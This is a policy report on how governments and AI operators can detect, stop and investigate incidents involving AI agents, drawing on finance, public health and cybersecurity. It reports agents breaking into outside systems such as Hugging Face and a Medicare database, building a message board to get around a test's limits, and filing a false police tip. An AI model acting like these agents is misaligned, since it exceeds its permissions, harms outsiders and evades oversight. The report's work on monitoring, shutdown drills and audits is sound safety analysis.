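#### Early on thin evidence, or late on good evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose rules that don't work or aren't needed, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened.

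The choice depends partly on how easily a government can correct a mistake. Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that a type of test is dangerous, and they need six months to find out. If the tests are dangerous, they cause $100 million of harm a month. Banning them costs $10 million a month whether or not they are dangerous.

- Waiting has an expected cost of $120 million (0.2 × 6 × $100 million).
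- Banning the tests now and lifting the ban after six months if it proves unnecessary costs $60 million in those six months.
- If an unnecessary ban instead stays in place for five years, the expected cost of acting now is $492 million, because the 80 per cent chance of a mistake adds another 54 months of cost (60 + 0.8 × 54 × 10).

With these invented figures, acting early is better only if someone can lift the ban later. The calculation also assumes that officials keep learning during the ban, but they may not, because banned tests produce no evidence. Allowing a few closely supervised tests would help them learn.

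### Four ways to act earlier

#### Triggers agreed in advance

A legislature can decide in advance what evidence will require a response. The AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is already a simple trigger. A trigger based on agents' conduct could require every frontier developer to search its recent runs once one developer confirms that an agent broke into an outside system.

OpenAI made such a link on 20 July 2026. An order to other developers a week later might have uncovered Anthropic's false police tip of 18 July about two months before the company found it. But Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models on 30 July and still didn't find the tip until September, so the order would have needed to cover ordinary web tests as well as hacking tests.

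The objection to legal triggers is that they can miss events or fire needlessly. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a kill switch works only for events that someone anticipated, and the same is true of legal triggers. A trigger should therefore start with a minor step, such as a search or a short pause, and leave more disruptive measures to an official who has seen the results.

#### Delegated technical standards

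Lawmakers can write a general duty into law, such as keeping reliable records of what agents do, and let a technical body specify how to meet it. The body can then update the details without a new law.

Companies may end up writing their own rules, though. Industry supplies most of the members of the European body that drafts the AI Act's standards, and groups with less money often can't afford to take part. Critics also said leading US developers had privileged access late in the drafting of the EU code. The finished code lets developers choose measures they consider "appropriate", and it lists incident monitoring tools for agents without requiring them.

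Excluding the companies would be a mistake because governments need their knowledge. Paying independent experts to take part and publishing the reasons for each major change would make it harder for the companies to capture the process. Delegation can still be slow. Work on the high-risk standards, for example, has taken more than three years.

#### Review dates

A review date forces officials to look at a rule again, and a sunset date ends the rule unless they renew it. Either could correct an early mistake before it becomes permanent, and the result of the calculation above depended on whether that happened.

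Every review of a rule gives companies another chance to lobby, and a distracted parliament could let a useful rule lapse. Officials could reasonably review a technical rule about monitoring every six months, with the old version staying in force until they replace it. A ban based on thin evidence should expire by default. The duty to warn a victim needs no expiry date, because the reason for it won't change when new models come out.

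#### Temporary emergency orders

An emergency order lets an authority require a pause before it has finished investigating. It would be most useful if a developer refused to stop tests that were still harming outsiders. In the known cases, the companies generally stopped the tests themselves once they recognised a serious incident, so an order would have helped less.

This remedy also carries the greatest risk of abuse. A government could use it to punish a company it dislikes or help a competitor, and a mistaken order could shut down a service that hospitals rely on. The company may not get a hearing until the damage is done. An order should therefore cover only the activity in question, come with written reasons and expire within days unless a court extends it. Even then, judges would need technical advice from someone other than the regulator and the company.

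### Where would extra capacity help most?

A shared incident centre would give companies one place to report at any hour. Its staff could find the right contact at an agency like Services Australia and check that someone had read the notice. The US AI Action Plan proposed a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security, led by the Department of Homeland Security. In the Medicare case, a centre with a wider remit could have saved a day or two before the agency's cyber team saw the email, and most of the nine days before Australia's AI specialists heard. It would not have shortened OpenAI's 84-day delay. The centre would also need strong security, because it would hold details of unfixed weaknesses that would be dangerous if leaked.

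Developers can also warn one another. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides, describes the information exchange run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Members share vulnerabilities in models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities. None of these categories clearly covers an agent that builds a message board to get around a test's limits, so the Forum could usefully add a category for near misses.

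The slides warn that companies might share less if exchanges accidentally trigger reporting duties. That's a fair concern, but private sharing shouldn't replace a warning to the victim. The slides also caution that a reporting mandate is no substitute for the ability to respond, and Australia's experience supports this.

Evaluators placed inside companies could shorten the longest delays. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Anthropic committed to it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could see odd behaviour long before any authority received a report. But OpenAI's own staff saw the message board in May, and seeing it wasn't enough. The evaluator would need to work for someone other than the company and be allowed to contact an authority without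 the company's approval. Even good evaluators would cover only a handful of developers.

Independent investigators can find out why an incident happened after it is over. METR called for such investigations after examining the Hugging Face attack under limits agreed with OpenAI. A public investigator with legal powers could choose which period to examine, demand the logs and question staff. The results might take months, too late to stop that incident, but they could prevent the next one at another company. The AI Act requires providers to investigate serious incidents, but Gardhouse and colleagues found no specific duty for providers of AI systems to report the results.

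A government that could fund only one of these would probably find the incident centre the quickest to set up. Embedded evaluators could save more time per incident, as long as someone outside the company listens to them.

### Self-policing or binding powers?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding". He has also vowed never to "stifle" AI.

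The practical case for self-policing is that companies already have the logs, the engineers and the ability to stop a run. OpenAI can pause a test in minutes if it wants to, while a regulator would first have to learn that the test exists. Companies can also change their monitors as soon as their models change, whereas a law could tie them to outdated methods. OpenAI also told Australia about the Medicare breach without any known legal duty to do so.

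Defenders can add that governments haven't earned much trust as supervisors. Governments pay too little to attract specialists, and political leaders may use emergency powers for other purposes. An outside auditor could examine a company's controls without giving officials power over its research.

One reason for binding powers is to protect people outside the company. Services Australia had no say in how long OpenAI investigated before sending its email, and the owner of the German wiki got no notice before the press report. A company can avoid embarrassment by staying silent, but this leaves the victim with much of the risk. A developer that pauses on its own can also lose ground to one that continues. A common rule removes some of that disadvantage and also applies to companies that never signed the accord.

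OpenAI and Anthropic accept part of this argument. They told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. They may support it because they prefer one predictable rule to a public scandal in each country, but that motive doesn't make the rule worse.

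The case for self-policing is stronger than the case for binding powers for technical methods, because a regulator is unlikely to know which monitor works best on a model that came out last week. The reverse is true for notifying victims, because the company has a conflict of interest and the victim needs only a few facts. A law could require companies to notify victims promptly, preserve evidence and answer investigators truthfully, while letting them design their own monitors.

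Governments can prepare their own response without waiting for such a law. They can publish an emergency contact for AI incidents, route it to a team that is on duty at night, and give that team the phone numbers of the people who run each public system.

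## What have other fields learned about acting on warnings?

Stock markets, health ministries and computer security teams were dealing with missed warnings long before AI agents existed. Several have recorded when each step of a response happened, and a few have measured whether a change made them respond faster.

### Knight Capital's unread emails

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

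In late July, Knight was installing new code on eight servers, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. An engineering change in 2005 had also disabled the count that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete. As a result, 212 customer orders set off about four million trades on 1 August.

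At 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before trading began. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had had a procedure for including the emails in its monitoring. That seems right, although whoever read the emails would also have needed to know that Power Peg was obsolete and shouldn't have appeared in any message.

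When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, fell behind during heavy trading and couldn't block orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy or sell. One of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies, but the firm hadn't put one on the router.

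Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. If the loss had built up evenly, at about $10 million a minute, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

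An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 already required brokers to have controls against such errors, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met it. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under that rule. It also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software releases, trading limits and incident response. The order came too early to measure whether these remedies worked.

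The SEC also criticised how Knight had handled an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. Similarly, in July 2026, OpenAI's responders rebuilt a server that agents had taken over but left the agents' behaviour unchanged.

Some of the controls Knight lacked would be hard to apply to AI agents. Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it, and a large mismatch would have been an obvious fault. There is no correct number of steps to compare an agent's activity against. Deleting the Power Peg code would have removed Knight's problem for good, whereas an agent may find another way to do what a developer has blocked.

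Knight was losing $10 million a minute of its own money and still couldn't decide to disconnect its system. An operator whose agent breaks into somebody else's database may have less reason to act quickly, because it may lose nothing that day. An AI company therefore shouldn't assume that its staff will be able to decide whether to disconnect an agent during an incident.

### The Flash Crash: five seconds and ten years

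On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. According to preliminary figures in slides from the SEC (2010), the S&P 500 was down 4.35 per cent for the day at 2:40 p.m. and 8.58 per cent a few minutes later. One firm's program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the index, had sold about 35,000 by 2:45 p.m.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), found that selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers came forward. Prices stabilised when trading resumed. CME Group (2010) said its controls had worked as designed. It owns the exchange, so it has an interest in saying so, but the SEC's slides also date the start of the rebound to the pause.

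The pause's exact effect is unknown because nobody can rerun the afternoon without it. It also covered only one market, and individual shares kept trading. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60 per cent away from the shares' value moments earlier.

The exchanges had recorded an enormous amount of data, but some of it reached traders late. For more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were 5 to 20 seconds late or worse, according to ForexLive (2010). A person or program relying on those quotes would have been reacting to outdated prices.

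Reconstructing the crash took much longer than the crash itself. According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), regulators had to assemble data on over 19 billion traded shares and millisecond-by-millisecond quotes for more than 7,800 securities for their first report. They published preliminary findings after 12 days (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). The full findings are dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

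#### Trading halts

Regulators changed the rules before they had a full explanation. On 10 June 2010, 16 weeks before the final report, the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual large-company shares, which paused trading for five minutes if a price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

In April 2013, exchanges began replacing these breakers with Limit Up-Limit Down, which sets a moving band around each share's recent average price and prevents trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The band prevents many trades like the absurd ones of 2010, whereas the earlier breakers paused trading after a large move.

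Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market to a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500. The fall on 6 May 2010 was large enough to have triggered a halt under the new threshold. The new rule was used four times in March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States.

These halts do stop trading when the rules require it, but it's harder to tell whether they leave investors better off. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it difficult to work out what some investment funds were worth. Many automatic stops triggering together can create a problem that no single stop would.

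#### The consolidated audit trail

The other reform was a single database of orders, the consolidated audit trail. In 2010, exchanges and brokers kept separate records in different formats, so investigators had to piece together an order's path across the market. The new system tracks each order from when a broker receives it through every change, transfer and trade.

The SEC adopted the rule for the audit trail in July 2012 and approved a detailed plan in November 2016. Brokers began sending data in June 2020, about ten years after the crash. It took this long partly because the exchanges and brokers had to agree on formats, costs and security for the records of an entire market.

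The audit trail helps investigators find out who did what, but it can't stop a crash in progress. A trading halt works even when nobody understands the cause. AI companies and governments need both kinds of tool, but they shouldn't delay a simple way to stop agents while they work on a large project to standardise agents' logs. A log format that took ten years to agree on would also probably be designed for agents no longer in use.

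In one respect, stopping an agent is harder than halting trading in a share, because no single number measures whether an agent is misbehaving. A share has a price that everyone can see, and regulators can define an extreme move as a percentage. An operator can limit an agent's spending, outside connections or actions per hour, but the agent can do serious harm within all of those limits.

A market halt also treats every trader alike, so no firm loses ground by stopping, as an AI developer that pauses alone can.

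### Outbreaks and the 7-1-7 target

Public health has the best data on where delays occur. Under the 7-1-7 target, proposed in 2021, a health system should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification. The actions include sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients and informing the public. Completing all seven shows that an effective response has begun, though the outbreak may continue.

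*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 past outbreaks and other health threats in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials went through the records to find when each step had happened and what had slowed it down. Only 11 of the 41 met all three targets.

Two later studies cover more events. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) assessed 1,435 events in Thailand. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* (Moussana, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter time limits to 83 outbreaks in the World Health Organization's African Region.

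| Study | Events | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 | 41 | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| WHO African Region, 2024 | 83 | 40% (under 3 days) | 73% (1 day) | 59% (response started within 2 days) | Not given |

The Thai figures show how small failures add up. Each step succeeded in roughly three-quarters or more of cases, but only half of the events passed all three, which is about what one would expect if failures at different steps were unrelated (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83 = 0.52).

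In the five-country study, responders took a first action within a day of notification in 80 per cent of events, but completed all the early actions within seven days in fewer than half. An AI company that reports only the time it began responding could therefore seem much faster than it is.

#### What slowed the responses

In the five countries, the most common obstacle to detection was that health workers didn't know about the disease or didn't suspect it. This accounted for 12 of the 41 obstacles that officials identified. Notification most often failed because the people who had detected the event didn't tell the right authority. The most common obstacle to the response was a lack of money or other resources at the start.

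Outbreaks of familiar diseases did worst. None of the ten outbreaks of measles, polio and yellow fever met the full target, while six of the 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, did. One likely reason is that a haemorrhagic fever alarms people immediately, but a few cases of measles may look routine. OpenAI's responders faced a similar problem on 27 June, when hacking activity during a hacking test looked normal.

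Some obstacles were easy to remove once officials had found them. In one part of Thailand, staff were late to detect a diarrhoea outbreak in a camp because aid workers there were using the wrong channels to contact local health officials. Officials changed the rules for sharing data.

Funding a quick response took more planning. In a 2016 survey, no Nigerian state reported having dedicated outbreak funds it could use within 24 hours, according to *Establishing event-based surveillance system in Nigeria*. Nigeria later set up a fund for early investigations, and the median response time then fell from six days to two, according to a separate evaluation by Bochner and colleagues. Other improvements made during that time may have contributed, but this is still one of the few measured effects of a specific change.

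#### Does faster mean fewer deaths?

Responding faster to outbreaks almost certainly reduces illness and death from many diseases, but the evidence comes mainly from models. *Estimating the impact of decreasing vaccination response times for outbreaks* simulated vaccination campaigns that began within 15 days of an outbreak, as the 7-1-7 target would require. Compared with the usual delays, this reduced the expected burden of cases and deaths by about 80 per cent for cholera and 35 per cent for meningitis. *How mathematical modelling can inform outbreak response vaccination* describes another model, in which vaccinating 60 days later would have more than doubled the deaths in Angola's 2015–16 yellow fever outbreak.

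Bochner and colleagues didn't test whether outbreaks that met the target caused less illness. Countries chose events that represented their main risks and had usable records, so the sample wasn't random. Officials assessed their own work, and three of the study's authors had helped to propose the target. The Thai study avoids the selection problem by including every event that met the national criteria, though officials there also assessed their own system.

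Missing records limit this kind of research. In Uganda, investigators had complete documentation for only 82 of 129 outbreaks, according to *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies*. Badly recorded outbreaks probably also had slow responses, in which case studies that leave them out make a health system look better than it is.

#### Agents aren't pathogens

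Seven days is far too long for most incidents with agents. At the 160 actions an hour seen at Hugging Face, agents would take nearly 27,000 actions in a week. Even a late response to an outbreak can save lives, because new cases keep appearing, but an agent may have finished its break-in before anybody notices.

This definition of "detection" doesn't suit AI monitoring either. Bochner and colleagues count an outbreak as detected when somebody first records it in any system. By that standard, OpenAI detected the Medicare breach immediately rather than after 55 days, because its logs contained the agent's actions.

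Sick people also usually seek help, and doctors rarely have a commercial reason to hide an outbreak. But people harmed by an AI agent may not notice, and the agent's operator may prefer that nobody finds out.

### How long do intruders stay undetected?

Computer security teams track "dwell time", the number of days an intruder is inside a system before someone detects them. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, gives a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel, so it has still fallen by about 90 per cent since then.

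OpenAI's 55 days in the Medicare case and Anthropic's 72 in the Philadelphia case were about four and five times this median. Two cases are too few to show that AI companies are generally slower. However, an operator should find it easier to detect its own agent than a stranger who is trying to hide, because the operator runs the agent and can record everything it does.

Mandiant's figures come from attacks that its consultants investigated. Companies seldom need outside consultants when they remove an intruder within an hour, and they don't call them about an intruder they never notice. The sample therefore leaves out the quickest and slowest cases, and nobody knows how the median for all attacks compares.

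The mix of attackers also changes from year to year. Spies made up 16 per cent of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice the share in 2024, and the median for espionage cases was 122 days. The rise from 11 days to 14 may therefore have little to do with defenders. Changes in the mix may also explain part of the earlier fall. Ransomware gangs want their victims to know about the attack, and in 44 per cent of ransomware cases the attackers told the victim. More ransomware would lower the median even if defenders hadn't improved.

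CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports that companies found the intrusion themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent. The median time to discovery was nine days in those cases and 25 days when an outsider told them. The intrusions that companies miss are probably harder to find, so the gap doesn't prove that better internal monitoring saves 16 days.

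#### What night shifts can and can't do

Many large organisations have security staff on duty around the clock. A team that works from nine to five on weekdays is present for 40 of the 168 hours in a week. If alerts arrive at random times, they wait about 15 hours on average for someone to come in. Mandiant's overall median can't show how much round-the-clock staffing helps.

Removing that 15-hour wait would take less than a day off a 14-day dwell time. Most of those 14 days presumably pass because nobody recognises the intrusion, and extra staff can't respond without an alert. An agent taking 160 actions an hour, though, would take 2,400 actions in 15 hours. Night cover is therefore much more valuable once an operator has a monitor that reliably raises alerts.

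Even then, the alarm has to reach the people on duty, which OpenAI's notice to Services Australia didn't.

Some attacks move too fast for staff on any shift to respond in time. Criminal groups often specialise, with one group breaking in and handing over access to another, which carries out the damaging attack. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting arm, reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher recommends treating even minor alerts as urgent, which would be impractical for an operator with about 1,000 false alerts a day. Mandiant's other recommendation, to link related alerts and add context to them, is more realistic.

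Kutscher also warns that the usual 90 days of logs can't show how an intruder got in nearly 400 days earlier. Even a year of logs might not go back far enough.

### Which lessons have evidence behind them?

Three practices would have helped in several of these cases: assigning a reader to each signal, authorizing people or programs in advance to act, and timing each step separately.

The evidence for assigning someone to read warnings comes from case histories. Knight's emails went to a group, and nobody in it had the job of reading them. In the five-country study, officials said that having a designated person for disease surveillance helped with detection and notification, but nobody compared places with and without one. Assigning a reader takes so little effort that this evidence is enough to justify it, but it works only if that person can keep up. One person could easily have kept up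 with Knight's emails, which arrived about once a minute and all had the same message.

Granting authority in advance has the strongest support. The Chicago exchange's program could pause trading without human approval, and the recovery began within seconds. Nigeria's fund let investigators start work before finding the money, and the median response time fell by four days. Neither result comes from a controlled experiment, and the Nigerian one measured response time rather than illness. Together with Knight's failure to disconnect its router, they still support deciding before an incident who may stop an agent.

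Timing each step of a response separately, as the four delays do for AI incidents, can reveal problems that a total would hide. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* found that between 2017 and 2019 countries detected and ended outbreaks sooner but took longer to notify. Researchers have measured these differences well, but they haven't shown that timing the steps reduces harm by itself, and someone still has to fix the slow step.

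Operators should be more careful about copying specific time limits from other fields. Measles spreads in much the same way from year to year, so a health ministry can learn from old outbreaks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that agents change too fast for insurers to rely on past losses, and suggests testing current systems as well. A company deciding how quickly it must stop an agent has the same problem, because a limit based on last year's incidents may be too long for the agents it runs now.

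## How can a response process be tested before it is needed?

An operator that sets time limits for its response has to find out whether it can meet them. Known incidents are too few and too unrepresentative to show this, so the operator should also stage test incidents and time how staff handle ordinary alerts.

### What to measure

For each of the four delays, the operator should know the median and the slow end, such as the slowest one in 20. Three other figures show whether the response did any good:

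- the share of alerts that staff review within a set time, such as an hour
- the share of stops that worked, meaning that neither the agent nor anything it had started took another action
- the share of corrections that staff completed by their deadline

A correction is complete only when someone has shown that the old failure no longer happens. The server rebuild by OpenAI's responders in July 2026 wouldn't have counted as a complete correction, because agents were back on the internet about two days later.

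An average can hide the case that matters most. In this invented example, an operator has ten incidents in each of two quarters.

| Quarter | Hours from the agent's action to the stop | Mean | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Second | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1.5, 2, 63 | 7 | 0.6 | 63 |

The mean alone would not show a manager that anything had changed. If every agent copied 500 records an hour, the total was 35,000 records in each quarter, but a single incident accounted for 31,500 of them in the second. The median alone is even more misleading, because it suggests that staff became almost 12 times as fast. Neither figure would prompt the operator to ask why one agent ran for 63 hours, which the operator needs to know to reduce the damage.

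The figures should include incidents that are still open, counted at their current age. Otherwise the slowest cases are missing until somebody closes them.

### Planted events

In a planted event, a small group stages a harmless imitation of an incident without telling the people who should respond. For example, a scripted agent could log in with a decoy password that opens only an empty database. The organisers know when the event began, so they can measure how long detection takes or record that nobody noticed. They can also see whether an analyst who notices reaches someone with the authority to stop the agent.

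A test needs a fairly large number of planted events. If staff catch all 20, they could still be missing up to 14 per cent of similar events (1 − 0.05^(1/20), at 95 per cent confidence). They would have to catch 59 in a row to bring that upper limit below 5 per cent.

Planted events can do damage if staff shut down a real service or call the police, so an organiser has to be ready to stop the exercise. If planted events become too common, staff may assume that every strange alert is a test.

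### Live shutdown drills and night calls

In a live shutdown drill, staff stop an agent that is doing real work. The drill should include a helper agent and a scheduled job as well as the main agent. Staff measure the time from the stop order to the last action by any of the three. A drill on a copy of the system is less disruptive, but the copy may lack the accounts and permissions that make the real agent hard to stop.

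The drill tests whether the stop works, but not whether anyone would order it, which OpenAI's responders didn't do on 27 June.

Testing a published contact address takes much less effort. Someone sends a message at 3 am on a Saturday, says that it is a test, and asks for a reply from a person, not an automatic receipt. One such message would probably have revealed that Services Australia checked its security mailbox only once a day. The test measures only the first part of the uptake delay, because a quick reply doesn't prove that the recipient could fix a real weakness quickly.

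### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented incident and decide what they would do. This is a good way to find gaps in authority. For instance, a facilitator could ask a research team whom they would tell if they found agents using an improvised message board.

CISA held a four-hour AI exercise in June 2024 with companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. It helped the agency and the companies work out whom to contact at each other's organizations during an incident, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). A list of contacts is a modest result, but it is useful if people keep it up to date. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that a second exercise tested a draft playbook for collaboration.

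In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes one scenario, in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool. Officials are using the tool to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences, so participants have to decide what to do before they understand the fault. Brennen doesn't report how participants performed or whether they responded better afterwards.

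The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends quarterly tabletop exercises with different scenarios and people from several departments. It also recommends technical drills that measure response times, full-team simulations that include notifying regulators, and simulated attacks. In its sample table of duties, an engineer is responsible for taking a model offline, an incident commander is accountable for it, and legal staff are consulted. An exercise should test whether the engineer may act before legal staff reply, because waiting for them could leave a harmful agent running.

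The coalition bases its tabletop scenarios on attacks, which leaves out much of what has gone wrong with agents. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any attacker telling them to. In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents found that 95 per cent were unintentional. That sample predates today's agents and depends on what the media covered, but operators should also rehearse incidents that involve no attacker.

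Even a good tabletop exercise can't measure speed. Participants can revoke a password by saying so, and they already know that something is wrong.

### Japan's framework for evaluating incident response

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) sets out two criteria, observability and controllability. Observability is how well staff can follow a system's decisions, internal state and data flows in real time. Controllability is how well they can limit the damage, ideally by stopping only the faulty part. For an agent, that could mean cutting off one outside service while the agent continues the rest of its work.

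| | Staff can control the system | Staff can't control the system |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can observe it | Ideal | Limited control: they see the problem but can't intervene |
| Staff can't observe it | Limited observation: they can stop it but can't find the cause, so they may shut down too much | Unmanaged: the most dangerous state |

An assessment places a system in one of these four groups. It has no numerical score and no threshold for how much visibility or control is enough, so two assessors could easily disagree about the same agent. The book also has a checklist of five yes-or-no questions for executives, such as whether they recognise the need to monitor and control AI, but an executive could truthfully answer yes to all five without knowing who is on call.

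*AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), a presentation by the institute's chief researcher, recommends testing a response by recreating incidents that have happened. An agent's behaviour also depends on the users, data and tools it meets in operation, so replaying the tests from before deployment isn't enough. An operator could score its response process by recreating 20 incidents and counting how often staff find the cause within an hour, and how often they stop the agent without shutting down anything else.

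Nimura also acknowledges that the book doesn't specifically describe how to evaluate an organisation's readiness rather than the system's. This is a serious gap. The software firm in the password case would do well on both criteria, because its systems could detect and stop the agent within minutes, but the agent ran for 11 hours.

### A specimen set of time targets

The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks sets the same time limits for every disease. For agents, an operator could instead base each limit on how fast the harm builds up and whether anyone can undo it. The time available is the amount of harm the operator will accept divided by the rate at which it builds up.

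The targets below are an illustration with invented figures, not a recommended standard.

| Situation | Harm accepted | Time available | One way to divide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is about to make a large payment that nobody can reverse | None | None | A program or a person checks the payment first |
| An agent copies 500 private records an hour | 250 records | 30 minutes until the stop | 20 minutes to detect, 10 to decide |
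| A stranger has a 1 per cent chance each hour of finding an exposed password | A 5 per cent chance of theft | 5 hours until the password changes | 1 hour to detect, 1 to notify, 3 for the recipient to act |
| A hiring agent unfairly rejects five applicants a day | 50 rejections, if the employer can still reconsider them | 10 days until the stop | 7 days to detect, 3 to decide |

The hiring agent gets the longest limit because its harm is slow and the employer can reverse it. The employer can no longer do so after filling the job, so a vacancy that closes in a week needs a shorter limit.

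In the password case, the supplier's database stayed exposed for 62 hours, more than 12 times the specimen limit. The operator can't make the supplier act within three hours, but it can phone instead of writing to a general mailbox.

The limits also depend on how many agents are running. If four agents copy records at once, the 30 minutes shrink to seven and a half, and the operator would probably need a program to hold the agents automatically.

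The accepted harm is the most debatable figure in the table, because much of it falls on other people. An operator shouldn't decide alone how many of their records it is acceptable to lose. The operator and its customers could agree on the figure in a contract, but a regulator would have to set it for outsiders like the supplier.

### Who would check?

Internal auditors can see everything and could plant a test event every month. But they work for the company they are judging, so they should at least report to the board rather than to the managers who run the agents. Outside auditors are more independent, though they visit less often and the company usually pays them.

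Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audits to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

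The audit covers the developer's published safety framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. These mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a company could pass the audit without showing that it would handle another Medicare breach well. The duty to report critical incidents within 72 hours is in a different section of the bill, outside the audit's stated scope.

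An audit also depends on how precise the company's promises are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored only 54 per cent, three times the median. Some developers have since rewritten their frameworks, but auditors still face the same problem. An auditor can check whether a company reviewed 95 per cent of serious alerts within an hour, as promised, but almost any delay might satisfy a promise to respond promptly.

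The Illinois bill gives developers a reason to stay vague, because it requires them to comply with whatever they write. A regulator that wants response times would probably have to ask for them explicitly.

### Can good results be misleading?

Staff under pressure to meet a target may change the time at which they declare an incident. In the password case, the analyst recognised the problem eight hours after the login, and the firm sent the notice 24 hours after that. If the firm had recorded the recognition 22 hours late, its notification delay would have appeared to be two hours. But the detection delay would have grown from eight to 30 hours, and the total would still have been 32 hours. The operator should therefore always report the total time from the agent's first harmful action, using a log that responders can't edit.

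This doesn't help if staff never declare an incident. An auditor would need to reread some of the alerts that staff dismissed, starting with those in which an agent used a credential or reached an outside system. Planted events also help, because staff can't dismiss one without the organisers knowing.

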